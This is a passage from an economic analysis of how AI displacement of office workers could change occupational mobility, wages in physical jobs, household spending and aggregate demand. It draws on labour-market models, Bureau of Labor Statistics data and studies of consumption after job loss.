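If pay falls immediately, hardly anyone loses a job, but office staff earn 42 percent less and few of them move to other jobs. If pay hardly falls, almost a quarter of knowledge workers are out of work. Employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff, which suggests the lower rows are more realistic. However, Korinek and colleagues argue that a shock this large and visible would make pay cuts more common, as happened in 2009 and 2020.

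### Who changes occupation

In US survey data from 2010 to 2019, 19 percent of unemployed people from knowledge occupations who found a job found it outside those occupations, according to Korinek and colleagues. The share was 28 percent for sales and office workers and 10 percent for managers and professionals. Other occupations could therefore absorb clerks more easily than managers.

These rates show what people did when plenty of office jobs were available. A laid-off manager who could find another management job had little reason to try roofing, so the 10 percent is weak evidence of how many managers could do physical work if they had to. The figures also leave out some downward moves, because the broad definition of knowledge work includes an accountant who becomes a supermarket cashier.

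The main reason to expect a lower success rate is that so many people would be searching at once. For the modest scenario, Korinek and colleagues derive from the survey that searching outside one's own group is 17 percent as effective as searching within it. They lower this figure to 8 percent in the middle scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one, reasoning that thousands of people would be chasing jobs that employers had not yet created. They acknowledge that nobody can estimate these numbers precisely, because AI has not yet displaced enough people.

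The assumption has a large effect. In the model, someone searching in their own group has at most a 76 percent chance of finding a job in a given month, even with unlimited vacancies. Multiplying this maximum by the search penalty gives the highest possible monthly chance of moving into other work.

| Scenario | Effectiveness of searching outside the group | Best monthly chance of crossing | Shortest average wait, if no knowledge jobs are open |
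|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 17% | 13% | 8 months |
| Middle | 8% | 6% | 16 months |
| Extreme | 4% | 3% | 33 months |

The extreme scenario assumes that at most 3 percent of displaced office workers can move into physical jobs each month, however much builders and care homes advertise. Much of the 11.9 percent unemployment results from that assumption. If moving were as easy as it was in the 2010s, unemployment would be lower, but so would pay in other jobs.

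The American public expects something in between. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026 and told them that a normal job search takes about three months. The median respondent thought that someone displaced by AI in 2030 would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation. Respondents have no special knowledge of this, but their expectations may affect how much people save when they fear for their jobs.

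*Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment* (Wang and Wong, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, uses a different model of job search and reaches a much bleaker result. In the model, AI learns from workers, raises productivity and displaces them if they and their employer cannot agree new terms. With US data, the model implies that productivity triples and employment falls by 23 percent, with half of that fall in the first five years. Under other settings, growth continues and there are more jobs, so the 23 percent fall depends on AI's abilities levelling off. The model does show that productivity can rise greatly without all displaced workers finding new work.

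### Training and licences

Physical and in-person jobs differ more in their entry requirements than they do in the model. Someone can start as a kitchen helper or cleaner within days, or get a commercial driving licence in weeks. An electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, and registered nurses need at least two years of college and a licensing exam.

Most of the disruption in the three scenarios comes after 2027. An office worker who lost a job in 2028 and immediately began an electrical apprenticeship would qualify in 2032 or 2033. The worker would count as employed from the first day, but apprentices earn much less than qualified electricians. Experienced electricians also have to supervise apprentices, so a trade can't triple its intake in a year even if thousands of people apply. The model represents this limit by letting other employers advertise only part of their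 unfilled need each month. That part ranges from a tenth in the modest scenario to half in the extreme one, which seems optimistic because it assumes faster recruitment during the largest upheaval.

Some trades need workers now. Axios' *Blue-collar revenge* cites a National Association of Manufacturers estimate that US factories are short of about 450,000 workers. It also describes a training programme for factory maintenance technicians, offered in 16 states, whose early graduates earned an average of $95,000 a year within five years of graduating. A displaced administrator could do well on such a course, but people who choose and finish a technical course are probably better suited to the work than the average laid-off office worker.

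There are also few open jobs compared with the number of people who may need them. Filling all 450,000 factory vacancies would absorb a tenth of the 4.5 million people who have to move to other work in the middle scenario. In a Microsoft study reported by Axios, the 40 occupations most vulnerable to language models employed about 11 million people, while the 40 least vulnerable, such as roofing and dredging, employed about 5.5 million. If half the people in the first group moved to the second, the second would double in size. Physical and in-person work as a whole employs more than ten times as many people as that second group, but many of the jobs that are easiest to enter are among the worst paid. Some of the current demand for trades comes from building data centres, which will not continue at its present level indefinitely.

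### What displaced workers earn afterwards

In Korinek and colleagues' model, a software engineer who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. Real workers who change occupation usually start on less than that. They cite research showing that displaced workers who find new jobs earn 10 to 20 percent less, with the losses concentrated among those who change occupation.

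The losses can last for many years. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found in 1993 that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left struggling firms were still losing about 25 percent of their earlier earnings a year, on average, several years later. Davis and von Wachter found in 2011 that men who lost stable jobs in mass lay-offs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings over the rest of their careers if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent. Unemployment reaches 11.9 percent in the extreme scenario, so displaced workers would lose 2.8 years of earnings or more.

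Prospects for people who lose their jobs appear to have worsened recently. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), 3.3 million people who had been with their employer for at least three years lost their jobs between 2023 and 2025 because the employer closed, moved, cut their post or had too little work. In January 2026, 66.1 percent of them were working again, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent had left the labour force. Of those who had gone from one full-time job to another, 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from 62 percent in the survey two years earlier.

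Of the people who lost a full-time job and found new work, roughly 84 percent found another full-time job. If people who lost full-time jobs were re-employed at the average rate, only about 27 percent of them were back in full-time work at the same pay or better. Some of the others had lost their jobs only weeks before the survey and may still recover.

Office workers were no less likely than others to find work again. The re-employment rate was 65.3 percent for managers and professionals, 69.2 percent for sales and office staff and 65.2 percent for service workers, and these differences were not statistically significant. Age made a bigger difference, with 72.9 percent of people aged 25 to 54 back at work but only 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64. The model keeps the labour force fixed, so it leaves out people who gave up looking for work. In reality, measured unemployment could be moderate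 after a wave of office lay-offs partly because older workers had retired early.

The model leaves out the pay penalty for people who change occupation, and including it would have a modest effect on the totals. If about 8 million people move in the extreme scenario and each earns 15 percent less than established workers in the new occupation, total labour income drops by about 1 percent, which would turn the scenario's small gain into a small loss. The affected families would face this penalty on top of the usual gap between office and manual pay.

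### The crowding argument

Displaced office workers who find physical jobs may take them from someone else. In the model's normal conditions, about 1.4 percent of workers in other occupations leave their jobs each month and employers replace them, which creates about 850,000 openings. But most of the people who leave need another job too. If a former office manager fills a cook's old job and the cook can't find a new one, the cook is unemployed instead of the manager.

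*The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* (Beaudry, Green and Sand, 2016) argues that US demand for cognitive work grew for years, then began to fall when the technology bubble burst in 2000. Highly skilled workers responded, according to the paper, by taking less skilled jobs and increasingly displacing less educated workers. These effects began before the 2008 financial crisis and became more obvious afterwards.

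The closest historical parallel to the crowding argument comes from the 2000s. Graduates found work, so their unemployment stayed low, but much of the harm fell on people with less education. The parallel is inexact because the change took more than a decade and competition from Chinese imports was also hurting less educated workers, so it is hard to say how much of the harm came from competition with graduates. An AI shock concentrated in a few years would leave less time for new kinds of work to appear, but it might also raise output much faster than anything did in the 2000s.

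Alap Shah, who helped write the Citrini scenario, makes the same argument about AI. In *If AI Causes an Office Job Wipeout, It’ll Cause Huge Problems*, Landymore quotes him as saying that perhaps five percent of people might lose their jobs within a couple of years and have to move into gig work and blue-collar jobs because there would be no other white-collar jobs to go to.

Krishna Guha, an economist at the investment bank Evercore ISI, replied that many manual workers would gain. He accepted that some would suffer, either from competition or because office workers could no longer afford their services. But he argued that cheap AI would increase demand for products that also require skilled manual work. Since manual productivity would rise much more slowly than AI's, workers with those skills would see "large relative wage gains". This is essentially the mechanism in Korinek and colleagues'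 model.

### When pay in other jobs would rise or fall

Under the formula, pay in physical and in-person jobs rises if output grows faster than the number of people in those jobs, and falls if newcomers increase that number faster than output grows.

If Shah's five percent of all employed people, about 8 million, moved into physical and in-person work, employment there would rise by about 13 percent. With total output unchanged, pay in those jobs would fall by 22 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 12 percent if it is 1. If AI raised output by 13 percent over the same period, pay would not fall. Guha's conclusion therefore holds only if the extra output is sold, and Shah's is most convincing if it is not. This disagreement can't be settled with the model, because it leaves out any fall in demand.

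Shah's argument also requires displaced office workers to find manual jobs. If most of the 8 million remained unemployed, weak spending would push down manual pay, rather than competition for jobs. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which contains the June 2028 memo, describes an imagined scenario in which a few hundred thousand professionals move into lower-paid work across US cities. Half a million newcomers would increase employment in physical and in-person jobs by less than 1 percent, which would lower pay there by less than 2 percent even with no growth in output. Too few people change jobs in the scenario for crowding alone to push down wages across the economy.

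Crowding could do far more damage in particular occupations. If the same half a million people all moved into an occupation with 2 million workers, such as a large category of driving or delivery, its workforce would grow by a quarter. The newcomers would probably concentrate in this way, because people who have been out of work for six months look for jobs that need no training. The essay mentions one offsetting change. New delivery apps compete for drivers by passing on 90 to 95 percent of the fee, which would help drivers until self-driving vehicles replaced them.

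The scarcity view is most plausible for trades with long training, such as electrical work and plumbing, while the crowding view fits delivery, cleaning and kitchen work. This is a problem for the cushioning argument, because most displaced office workers could not enter the trades with rising pay for several years, and their arrival would lower pay in the jobs they could take sooner. The model does not capture this because everyone in it outside knowledge work earns the same wage.

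Robots would further reduce the jobs open to displaced office workers. The model assumes that demand for people in driving and warehouse jobs keeps growing until 2030, although these would be the first physical jobs to be automated. If machines began to take over that work as office workers moved into it, more people would be competing for fewer openings.

### Pay in office and manual jobs so far

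Pay for manual work has not grown much faster than pay for office work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 8. Wages and salaries (not seasonally adjusted)* gives wage growth by occupation, not adjusted for inflation.

| Occupations | Year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction, maintenance and farming | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Service | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Production and transport | 3.5% | 3.2% |
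| Management and professional | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Office and administrative support | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Sales | 4.1% | 1.4% |

Pay grew fastest for construction and maintenance workers, half a percentage point faster than for managers and professionals. At that rate, closing a pay gap of one-third would take more than 50 years. Pay for service and production workers grew about as fast as pay for office workers. Office support staff, who are highly exposed to AI, had the same pay growth as drivers and factory workers. Pay growth slowed sharply only in sales, where commissions make pay more volatile, so one weak year is not good evidence of an AI effect.

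The white-collar pay advantage has nearly tripled since the early 1980s and kept growing in the three years to January 2026, according to The Economist's calculations, as reported by The News. Over the same three years, real pay rose by 9 percent for office and administrative workers and by 5 percent in professional and business services.

None of this rules out the middle or extreme scenario, because all three scenarios start from the same position in mid-2026 and hardly differ before 2028. By 2030, other workers' pay would have to rise relative to knowledge workers' pay by about 6 percent in the middle scenario and about 50 percent in the extreme one. To reach 6 percent, other workers' pay would have to grow about 1.7 percentage points a year faster on average. Construction and maintenance workers' pay is now growing faster than managers' and professionals' pay, but by less than a third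 of that.

Like the unemployment rate, the wage index can miss moves into lower-paid work, because it tracks pay for a fixed mix of jobs rather than for particular people.

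## How lost office pay changes household spending

A household that loses an office salary rarely cuts its spending by the same amount straight away. Severance pay, unemployment benefit and savings replace part of the lost income for some months, and the largest spending cut can come after the worker has found a new job at lower pay.

### One household, month by month

In a hypothetical household, the only earner is an accountant who makes $90,000 a year, or about $5,700 a month after tax. The household spends $5,200 a month and has $15,000 in the bank. The employer replaces the accountant with software and pays two months' severance, after which unemployment benefits begin.

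US unemployment benefits typically replace up to half of previous earnings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Did COVID-19 Unemployment Insurance Benefits Impact Consumer Spending and Employment?*. Half of this accountant's pay would be about $865 a week, but states cap weekly benefits. With a cap of $450, the level California chose in 2005, the accountant gets $1,950 a month, or 26 percent of the old salary. Well-paid office staff therefore lose more than half of their income.

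In *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, Ganong and Noel (2019) used bank records to follow 182,000 US households that received unemployment benefit between 2014 and 2016. The households' spending on everyday goods and services fell by 6 percent when the job ended, by less than 1 percent a month while benefits lasted, and by another 12 percent when benefits ran out, usually after six months. The table applies the first two declines to the accountant, who starts a physical job at $50,000 in the ninth month.

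| Period | Income per month | Spending per month | Savings at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lay-off | $5,700 | $5,200 | $15,000 |
| Months 1–2, severance | $5,700 | $4,900 | $16,600 |
| Months 3–8, benefits | $1,950 | $4,700 | $100 |
| Month 9 onwards, new job | $3,500 | $3,500 | $100 |

On benefits, the household has $3,750 a month less than before the lay-off but spends only $500 less, a marginal propensity to consume (MPC) of 0.13. In the new job, it has $2,200 a month less than before the lay-off and spends $1,700 less, an MPC of 0.77. The household spends a quarter less in the new job than it did on benefits.

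If the accountant had not found work by the ninth month, the household would have cut spending on necessities too. When benefits ended, households in the bank records spent 16 percent less on groceries and 15 percent less at drug stores, according to Microeconomic Insights' *Consumer spending during unemployment*. Spending fell in all 22 categories measured.

Spending fell further in a deep recession. Using a household survey from the 2008 financial crisis, *Consumption smoothing during the financial crisis* found that total spending fell to 83 percent of its earlier level by the second month of unemployment and to 70 percent by the thirtieth. Income had dropped to 37 percent. After people found work, their income recovered quickly, but their spending rose by only about 20 percent from its low point. That would bring a household from 70 percent of its earlier spending back to about 84 percent.

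Young people whom employers never hired get no severance and usually no unemployment benefit, because the benefit depends on previous earnings. They have no office salary to lose, so the economy instead loses spending they would have started, such as renting a flat or buying a car. Statistics on spending after job loss leave this out, although reduced hiring is the main form of displacement so far.

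### Why a permanent loss matters more

A household that plans ahead spreads a loss over the rest of its life. Suppose a worker of 45 expects to work for another 20 years and live for another 40. Ignoring interest, a one-off loss of $20,000 cuts the worker's spending by $500 a year. A loss of $20,000 in every remaining working year adds up to $400,000, which cuts spending by $10,000 a year. Income falls by $20,000 in the first year in both cases, but the permanent loss reduces spending by 20 times as much.

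In *Consumption Inequality and Partial Insurance* (2008), Blundell, Pistaferri and Preston compared how permanent and temporary income changes affected the spending of American married couples, using data from around 1980 to 1992. When a couple's disposable income fell permanently by 10 percent, its spending on everyday goods and services fell by about 6.4 percent. A temporary fall of the same size reduced spending by only about 0.5 percent. After the permanent fall, couples with a college education cut spending by 4.2 percent, and those without cut it by 9.4 percent. Graduates probably had more savings and better access to credit.

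Other studies find much stronger reactions to temporary changes. Boehm, Fize and Jaravel (2025), in *Five Facts about MPCs*, ran a randomised experiment in France and found that people spent 23 percent of a one-off, cash-like payment within a month. When the money came on a card whose balance expired after three weeks, they spent 61 percent. A household that planned perfectly would have responded much more similarly to the two payments, because it could have used the card for its ordinary groceries and saved its own money.

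Savings explain a good part of why some households' spending responds more than others' to a change in income. *Consumption Heterogeneity* (Crawley and Kuchler, 2023) found in Danish administrative records that households with more liquid wealth (money they can get at quickly, such as bank deposits) adjust their spending much less when their income changes. Jappelli and Pistaferri (2014) asked Italian households what they would do with an unexpected payment equal to a month's income. On average, households said they would spend 48 percent, but the share was roughly two-thirds for those with the least cash available and one-third for those with the most.

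| Study | Change in income | Households | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm and colleagues, France | One-off payment | All | 23% of the payment in one month |
| Jappelli and Pistaferri, Italy | Imagined one-off payment | Least cash | About two-thirds of the payment |
| Jappelli and Pistaferri, Italy | Imagined one-off payment | Most cash | About one-third of the payment |
| Blundell and colleagues, US | Permanent 10% fall in income | No college | Down 9.4% |
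| Blundell and colleagues, US | Permanent 10% fall in income | College | Down 4.2% |

Most of these estimates come from income gains, and losses may change spending more. Bunn, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) found that British households changed their spending much more after an unexpected fall in income than after an unexpected rise. A household with no savings can save a windfall, but after a loss it may have to spend less.

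Lack of savings only partly explains how unemployed households spend. Households in the American bank records knew that their benefits would stop after six months, and someone still out of work after five had about a 75 percent chance of reaching that point without a job. Yet they hardly cut back in advance. Ganong and Noel could reproduce this only by assuming that about a third of the people whose benefits ran out gave very little weight to the future. Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2022) found in *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* that the record increase in US unemployment benefits during the pandemic had a large effect on spending, even though many recipients had unusually high savings at the time.

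The 6 percent fall in spending at job loss probably understates the fall that AI would cause. Workers who lost jobs from 2014 to 2016 were searching in an improving market, and many could expect to find similar work. An accountant who believes that software has taken over accountancy has good reason to treat the loss as permanent. The accountant's household would start cutting spending in the first month, while severance was still arriving, so its savings would last longer.

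### Fear among people who still have jobs

People who expect to lose income have a reason to save beforehand. An office worker who thinks there is a one in ten chance of being laid off next year would sensibly build up a reserve by cutting current spending. Cars, new kitchens and holidays are the easiest purchases to put off.

*Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance* (Hendren, 2017) found in US survey data that households cut their food spending by 2 to 3 percent in the year before a member lost a job. Cars and furniture are easier to postpone buying than food, so spending on them may have fallen more. But the average worker who fears losing a job is less likely to lose it than the workers in these households were, and may cut spending by less.

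Small cuts by worried households matter because so many households could make them. Households headed by managers and professionals spent an average of $103,905 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Expenditures* series. A 2.5 percent cut would be about $2,600 a year. The accountant's household spends $20,400 less a year after the job change, so eight worried households would reduce spending by about as much as one displaced household. At any stage short of mass displacement, far more than eight office workers would still have jobs for each one who had lost a job.

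Precautionary saving fades once a household has built up its reserve and can spend normally again, but a displaced worker on lower pay has to keep spending less. Fear would therefore reduce spending most at the start, and the effect would last longer if each new generation of AI made the danger look greater.

### Who does the spending

The claim that losing office pay is especially dangerous depends on how much high earners spend, and published figures differ by a factor of about two. Moody's Analytics, an economic research firm, estimated in mid-2025 that the highest-income tenth of American households accounted for 49.2 percent of consumer spending. The government's household survey puts their share at 22.9 percent. Both figures appear in an article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026).

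Moody's doesn't observe what anyone buys. As Horwich (2026), in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?*, explains for the Minneapolis Fed, it combines Federal Reserve data on financial assets with a survey of household wealth to estimate how much each income group saves. It subtracts that from the group's disposable income and counts whatever is left as spending:

spending = disposable income − estimated saving

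The top tenth's share of spending is calculated from estimates of its income and saving, so an error in either changes the result. Suppose households have $100 of disposable income, save $5 and spend $95. If the top tenth receives $45 of the income and saves $3, it spends $42, or 44 percent of all spending. If it receives $35 and saves $4, it spends $31, or 33 percent. The income share is uncertain partly because high earners pay more of the tax. When Moody's changed its method to allow for this, its estimate of the top tenth's share of spending fell to 45.8 percent for 2025.

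The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks households directly about their spending. About 20,000 answer interviews on their larger and regular expenses, and about 11,000 keep diaries of frequent purchases. The survey captures less than 60 percent of the consumer spending in the national accounts. Some of the gap is deliberate, since the survey leaves out employer-paid health insurance, but people also forget or hide purchases, and the very rich are the most reluctant to take part. *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*, a Dallas Fed analysis by Hoham and Yang, reports that the top fifth receives 47 percent of income in this survey and 60 percent in a Federal Reserve survey that covers affluent households better.

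| Measure | Top tenth | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's, before the tax change | 49.2% (mid-2025) | – |
| Moody's, after the tax change | 45.8% (2025) | 60% (early 2026) |
| Hoham and Yang | – | 57% (2020 to mid-2025) |
| Government survey | 22.9% (2024) | 39% (2025) |
| Government survey, matched to the national accounts | 25.7% (2023) | – |

The 60 percent comes from Pringle's *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy* (2026), and the 39 percent follows from the averages in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026). Hoham and Yang used Moody's method with their own tax adjustment, so their similar result doesn't confirm that the method works.

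The consultancy Beacon Economics disputes the high figures. Congressional Budget Office data show that the top fifth receives about half of all income after taxes and benefits. Because high earners save more of their income than others do, their share of spending should be below half, not 60 percent. The economist Antoine Levy applies the same reasoning to the top tenth, which receives 30 to 37 percent of disposable income by most estimates. High earners' share of spending could exceed their share of income only if they borrowed or sold assets. Some do this when stock prices are high, but probably not on the scale needed to reach Moody's figure.

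The survey figure is more likely to be too low than too high, because rich people are more likely to refuse to answer. Matching the survey to the national accounts adds the kinds of spending it misses but doesn't correct for these refusals. The top tenth's true share of spending is probably between 26 and 37 percent. Mark Zandi, the Moody's economist responsible for the estimate, says he is more confident in the upward trend than in the level. The trend is also in doubt, because the matched series was slightly higher in 2000, at 26.3 percent, than in 2023.

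### High earners and exposed workers are different groups

None of these shares measures the spending that AI puts at risk. Zandi, writing in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), describes the top tenth as households making more than $275,000 a year. The United States has about 138 million households, so the top tenth contains roughly 14 million. If each of those households included two knowledge workers, they would account for 28 million of the 102 million knowledge workers on the broad definition, or just over a quarter. At least seven in ten knowledge workers must therefore live in households below the top tenth, unless many rich households have three or more earners.

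The top tenth also includes surgeons, business owners and people who live largely on investments. AI could make some of them richer, especially if they own shares in the companies that sell it. Customer service representatives and bookkeeping clerks are among the workers most exposed to AI, but most of them earn far less than $275,000.

The top fifth of households includes more ordinary office workers. It begins at a household income of $160,635 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, which two accountants earning $81,000 each would reach. *Tracking the K‑Shaped Economy* (2026), from the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics, finds that households earning more than $125,000, which include many office couples, have driven the growth in retail spending since 2023. But the difference in growth is modest. According to Horwich, spending in the same data rose by 36 percent for high-income households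 and 29 percent for low-income ones from 2020 to early 2026, before adjusting for inflation.

How much total consumer spending falls depends on the top tenth of households' share of spending, how many of those households lose pay, and how much they cut back. Suppose the top tenth does 30 percent of all spending, AI displaces an earner in one in ten of its households, and each affected household spends 20 percent less. Total consumer spending would fall by 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.6 percent. If the top tenth's share were 45.8 percent, Moody's figure, the fall would be 0.9 percent. The dispute over that share matters less than the uncertainty about how many households lose pay and how much they cut back.

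CitriniResearch's claim that white-collar workers are half of all employees but account for about 75 percent of discretionary spending also looks too high. It implies that they spend three times as much per person on non-essentials as other workers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, households headed by managers and professionals, the best-paid office workers, spent $104,894 on everything in 2023, 1.6 times the $65,040 spent by households headed by service workers. The ratio is bound to be higher for non-essentials, and the bureau's survey misses some rich households. But the claim also leaves out retired people, who do a good deal of discretionary spending.

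Hoham and Yang argue that the economy is slightly less sensitive to job losses when high earners do more of the spending, because they can draw on assets as well as wages. In their model, a rise in unemployment from 4 to 6 percent has only a small effect on total spending, and the effect is smaller still when spending is concentrated in this way. This is reasonable for the mild, temporary recession they simulate. A permanent loss of office careers would reduce lifetime income by much more, so the result provides little evidence about the extreme AI scenarios.

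### The same number of jobs lost in office and physical work

Knowledge workers lose more income when they lose a job, but they tend to cut spending less for each dollar lost. The comparison below weighs these two effects. It uses official median pay for May 2024 and assumes that 100,000 workers in each group are out of work for six months, then return to their old pay. Benefits replace half of earnings up to $450 a week. The Italian MPCs are used, at one-third for finance staff, who are likely to have savings, and two-thirds for everyone else.

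| Occupations | Median pay | Pay lost | Benefits | Net loss per worker | Fall in spending, 100,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and finance | $80,920 | $40,500 | $11,700 | $28,800 | $0.96 billion |
| Office support | $46,320 | $23,200 | $11,600 | $11,600 | $0.77 billion |
| Construction | $58,360 | $29,200 | $11,700 | $17,500 | $1.17 billion |
| Food preparation and serving | $34,130 | $17,100 | $8,500 | $8,500 | $0.57 billion |

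In this case, losing construction jobs reduces spending most, although finance workers each lose over $11,000 more than construction workers. Losing finance jobs would reduce spending more if finance workers' marginal propensity to consume (MPC) were above about 0.4. Office support staff earn less than construction workers, and benefits replace half their pay, so losing their jobs reduces spending less than losing construction jobs at any reasonable MPC.

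If finance workers can never return to finance, the ranking changes and each of them cuts spending by more than each displaced builder. Suppose finance workers move into physical jobs at $50,000, a permanent loss of $30,920 a year, while builders find other building work at 15 percent less, a loss of $8,754 a year. The American estimates for permanent losses can serve as rough marginal propensities to consume for households that spend nearly all their income: 0.42 for finance workers, most of whom have degrees, and 0.94 for builders. Each finance worker then cuts spending by about $13,000 a year and each builder by about $8,200. Higher earners pay less tax when their income falls, which narrows this gap but doesn't close it.

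With these MPCs, a lost office job reduces spending more than a lost building job only if the office worker's permanent loss is at least 2.2 times the builder's (0.94 ÷ 0.42). An analyst who becomes a driver easily meets that condition, but a clerk who moves to a physical job at the same pay does not. If builders' occupation disappeared and they moved to food service at $34,130, each would cut spending by nearly $23,000, far more than the finance worker.

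Automating office work first is more dangerous than automating physical work first for well-paid professionals whose pay drops sharply and stays low. It is less dangerous for the 30 million people in sales and office support, whose pay is often close to that of physical jobs, provided enough of those jobs are available.

### From the office to the restaurant

When households that lose office pay cut their spending, businesses lose the same amount in sales. Some of that loss falls on foreign manufacturers or streaming companies, but restaurants, hairdressers, builders and cleaners depend on customers nearby. A company that halves its office staff also needs fewer cleaners, security guards and canteen workers, and may cancel the refurbishment of a floor it no longer uses.

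A drop in one household's spending has, by itself, a fairly small effect on local jobs. Suppose half of the $20,400 a year that the accountant's household no longer spends would have gone to local businesses that take in $80,000 per employee. Those businesses lose $10,200 a year in sales, enough to support about an eighth of a job. They may not lay anyone off over a loss that small, but if 800 households cut their spending by the same amount, about 100 jobs would be lost.

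Studies of real places find larger effects, because they also include the effects of employers' purchases, house prices, local taxes and people moving in or out. A local job multiplier is the number of jobs a place gains or loses for each job gained or lost in an industry that sells to the rest of the country, though some researchers count the original job and others don't. In *Local Multipliers* (2010), Moretti found that each extra manufacturing job in an American city led to 1.6 further jobs in local services. A skilled job led to 2.5 and an unskilled one to 1, which fits the idea that better-paid workers buy more local services. Bartik and Sotherland (2019) later estimated less than one further job in a typical place.

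Those studies mostly measure growth, and a growing city attracts newcomers who bring their own spending. Displaced workers often stay where they are and keep buying some things, so the same multiplier may not apply to job losses. Black, McKinnish and Sanders (2005) compared job gains and losses in American coal counties. Every ten mining jobs gained in the 1970s boom created fewer than two jobs in local construction, shops and services, while every ten lost in the 1980s bust destroyed about 3.5. The bust figure is well below Moretti's multiplier but more relevant to a wave of job losses.

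Job losses in one sector can lower pay in others, as happened in regions that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. Where imports per worker rose by $1,000 more than elsewhere over a decade, weekly pay outside manufacturing fell by about 0.8 percent relative to other places. The pay of remaining factory workers did not measurably change, though factories may have dismissed their lowest-paid staff first, which would raise the average. Among people without a college education, employment outside manufacturing fell almost as much as employment in it. Their later work found that the damage was still visible in 2019, long after import growth had levelled off.

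Workers in shops, restaurants and building firms faced no direct competition from foreign firms or machines, but they still lost out because former factory workers spent less and competed with them for work. The study can't separate these two causes, and both would operate if AI displaced office workers. Evidence from the 2008 recession better isolates the effect of lower spending. Mian and Sufi (2014) found that counties where households lost the most housing wealth also lost the most jobs in restaurants and shops, which sell locally, but not in industries that sell across the country.

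Office work is concentrated in large cities, and the pandemic gave a partial preview of how those cities might be affected. *The Geography of Remote Work* (2022), by Althoff, Eckert and colleagues, found that when well-paid office staff began working from home, they stopped spending at city-centre businesses, and low-paid service workers in big cities bore most of the economic harm. Infection and closures account for some of this. But those office staff still had their salaries and could spend the money elsewhere or later, which workers displaced by AI could not. Cooks and cleaners in large cities can, however, look for work with more kinds of employer than those in factory towns.

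These local losses could undo much of the growth in physical and in-person work predicted in the cushioning argument. In the middle scenario by Korinek and colleagues, about 4 million knowledge jobs disappear by 2030 and other occupations grow by 4.6 percent, or about 2.8 million jobs at today's level of employment. If each lost office job took 0.35 of a local job with it, as in the coal counties, 1.4 million physical and in-person jobs would disappear even if no physical work were automated. That is half of the expected gain. The national loss could be smaller, since money that leaves one city may be spent in another, or larger, if the workers who lose those local jobs also cut their spending.

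## How lower wage income could turn into an economy-wide slump

When office workers lose pay, other people receive the money, so total demand need not fall. CitriniResearch gives the example of a company that cuts its yearly spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Of the $30 million that staff lose, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and the company keeps the other $15 million, which it can pay to shareholders, invest or pass on to customers as lower prices. If everyone who gains spends the money as readily as the staff did, demand stays the same.

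For demand to fall, the people who gain must also spend less of the money than the staff would have, and interest rates and prices must not adjust enough to make up the difference. Normally, when owners save more, lenders have more money to offer and interest rates fall, which encourages firms and home buyers to borrow and spend. A slump happens only if something blocks this adjustment, such as a central bank that keeps rates too high, or rates that are already close to zero.

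### How much less owners spend

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes an island with 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants at most ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When machines take over the fishing, the fishermen move to the coconut groves. They still earn wages and can buy cheaper fish, so output rises. When machines take over the groves too, the workers have nothing to spend, so the only demand left is the owners' 200 items a day, although the machines could supply 10,000.

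The first stage of the island example illustrates the cushioning argument. Output rises because every fisherman immediately finds work in the groves and pay there holds up when they arrive.

Imas also puts numbers on the second stage. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. Workers receive 60 percent of income, so the average MPC is 0.62. Households also spend $38 regardless of their income. Total output is then:

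output = fixed spending ÷ (1 − average MPC) = 38 ÷ 0.38 = $100

If the labour share falls to 5 percent, the average marginal propensity to consume (MPC) drops to 0.235. Lower prices raise fixed spending only slightly, to $40, because people want only so much of each product. Output falls to about $52.

Imas thinks AI probably won't shrink the economy, partly because the labour share would have to fall a long way. That depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. In his example, with fixed spending of $40, output shrinks if the labour share drops below 57 percent. If fixed spending rose to $50, output would shrink only if the share dropped below 43 percent.

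A better reason to doubt this version is that it leaves out investment, so whatever owners save disappears from the economy. When Imas adds investment, it starts at 15 percent of output, and it would have to rise above 50 percent to keep output at $100 after the collapse. If interest rates can't fall far enough to raise investment that much, output drops to about $37. He expects owners to find new things to buy, and governments to step in, before output falls that far.

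### Fornaro and Wolf's model

A much smaller fall in the labour share causes a slump in Fornaro and Wolf's model (*Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, 2026). Workers make up nine-tenths of the population and spend all their pay. The richest tenth are capitalists, who own the machines and save much of any extra income because they value wealth for its own sake. Wages in dollars adjust slowly. AI raises the share of tasks that machines do from 40 to 43 percent. In the model, the owners' share of income equals the machines' share of tasks, so the labour share falls from 60 to 57 percent.

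Suppose the central bank keeps the interest rate, after allowing for inflation, where it was. Workers spend exactly what they earn, so the owners' income has to come from the rest of spending, which is capitalists' own consumption plus firms' investment. Out of an original output of $100, that was $40, and it doesn't change. Automation gives firms a reason to buy more machines, but weak sales give them a reason to buy fewer, and in this model the two effects cancel out exactly. The $40 now has to be 43 percent of output:

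output = 40 ÷ 0.43 = $93

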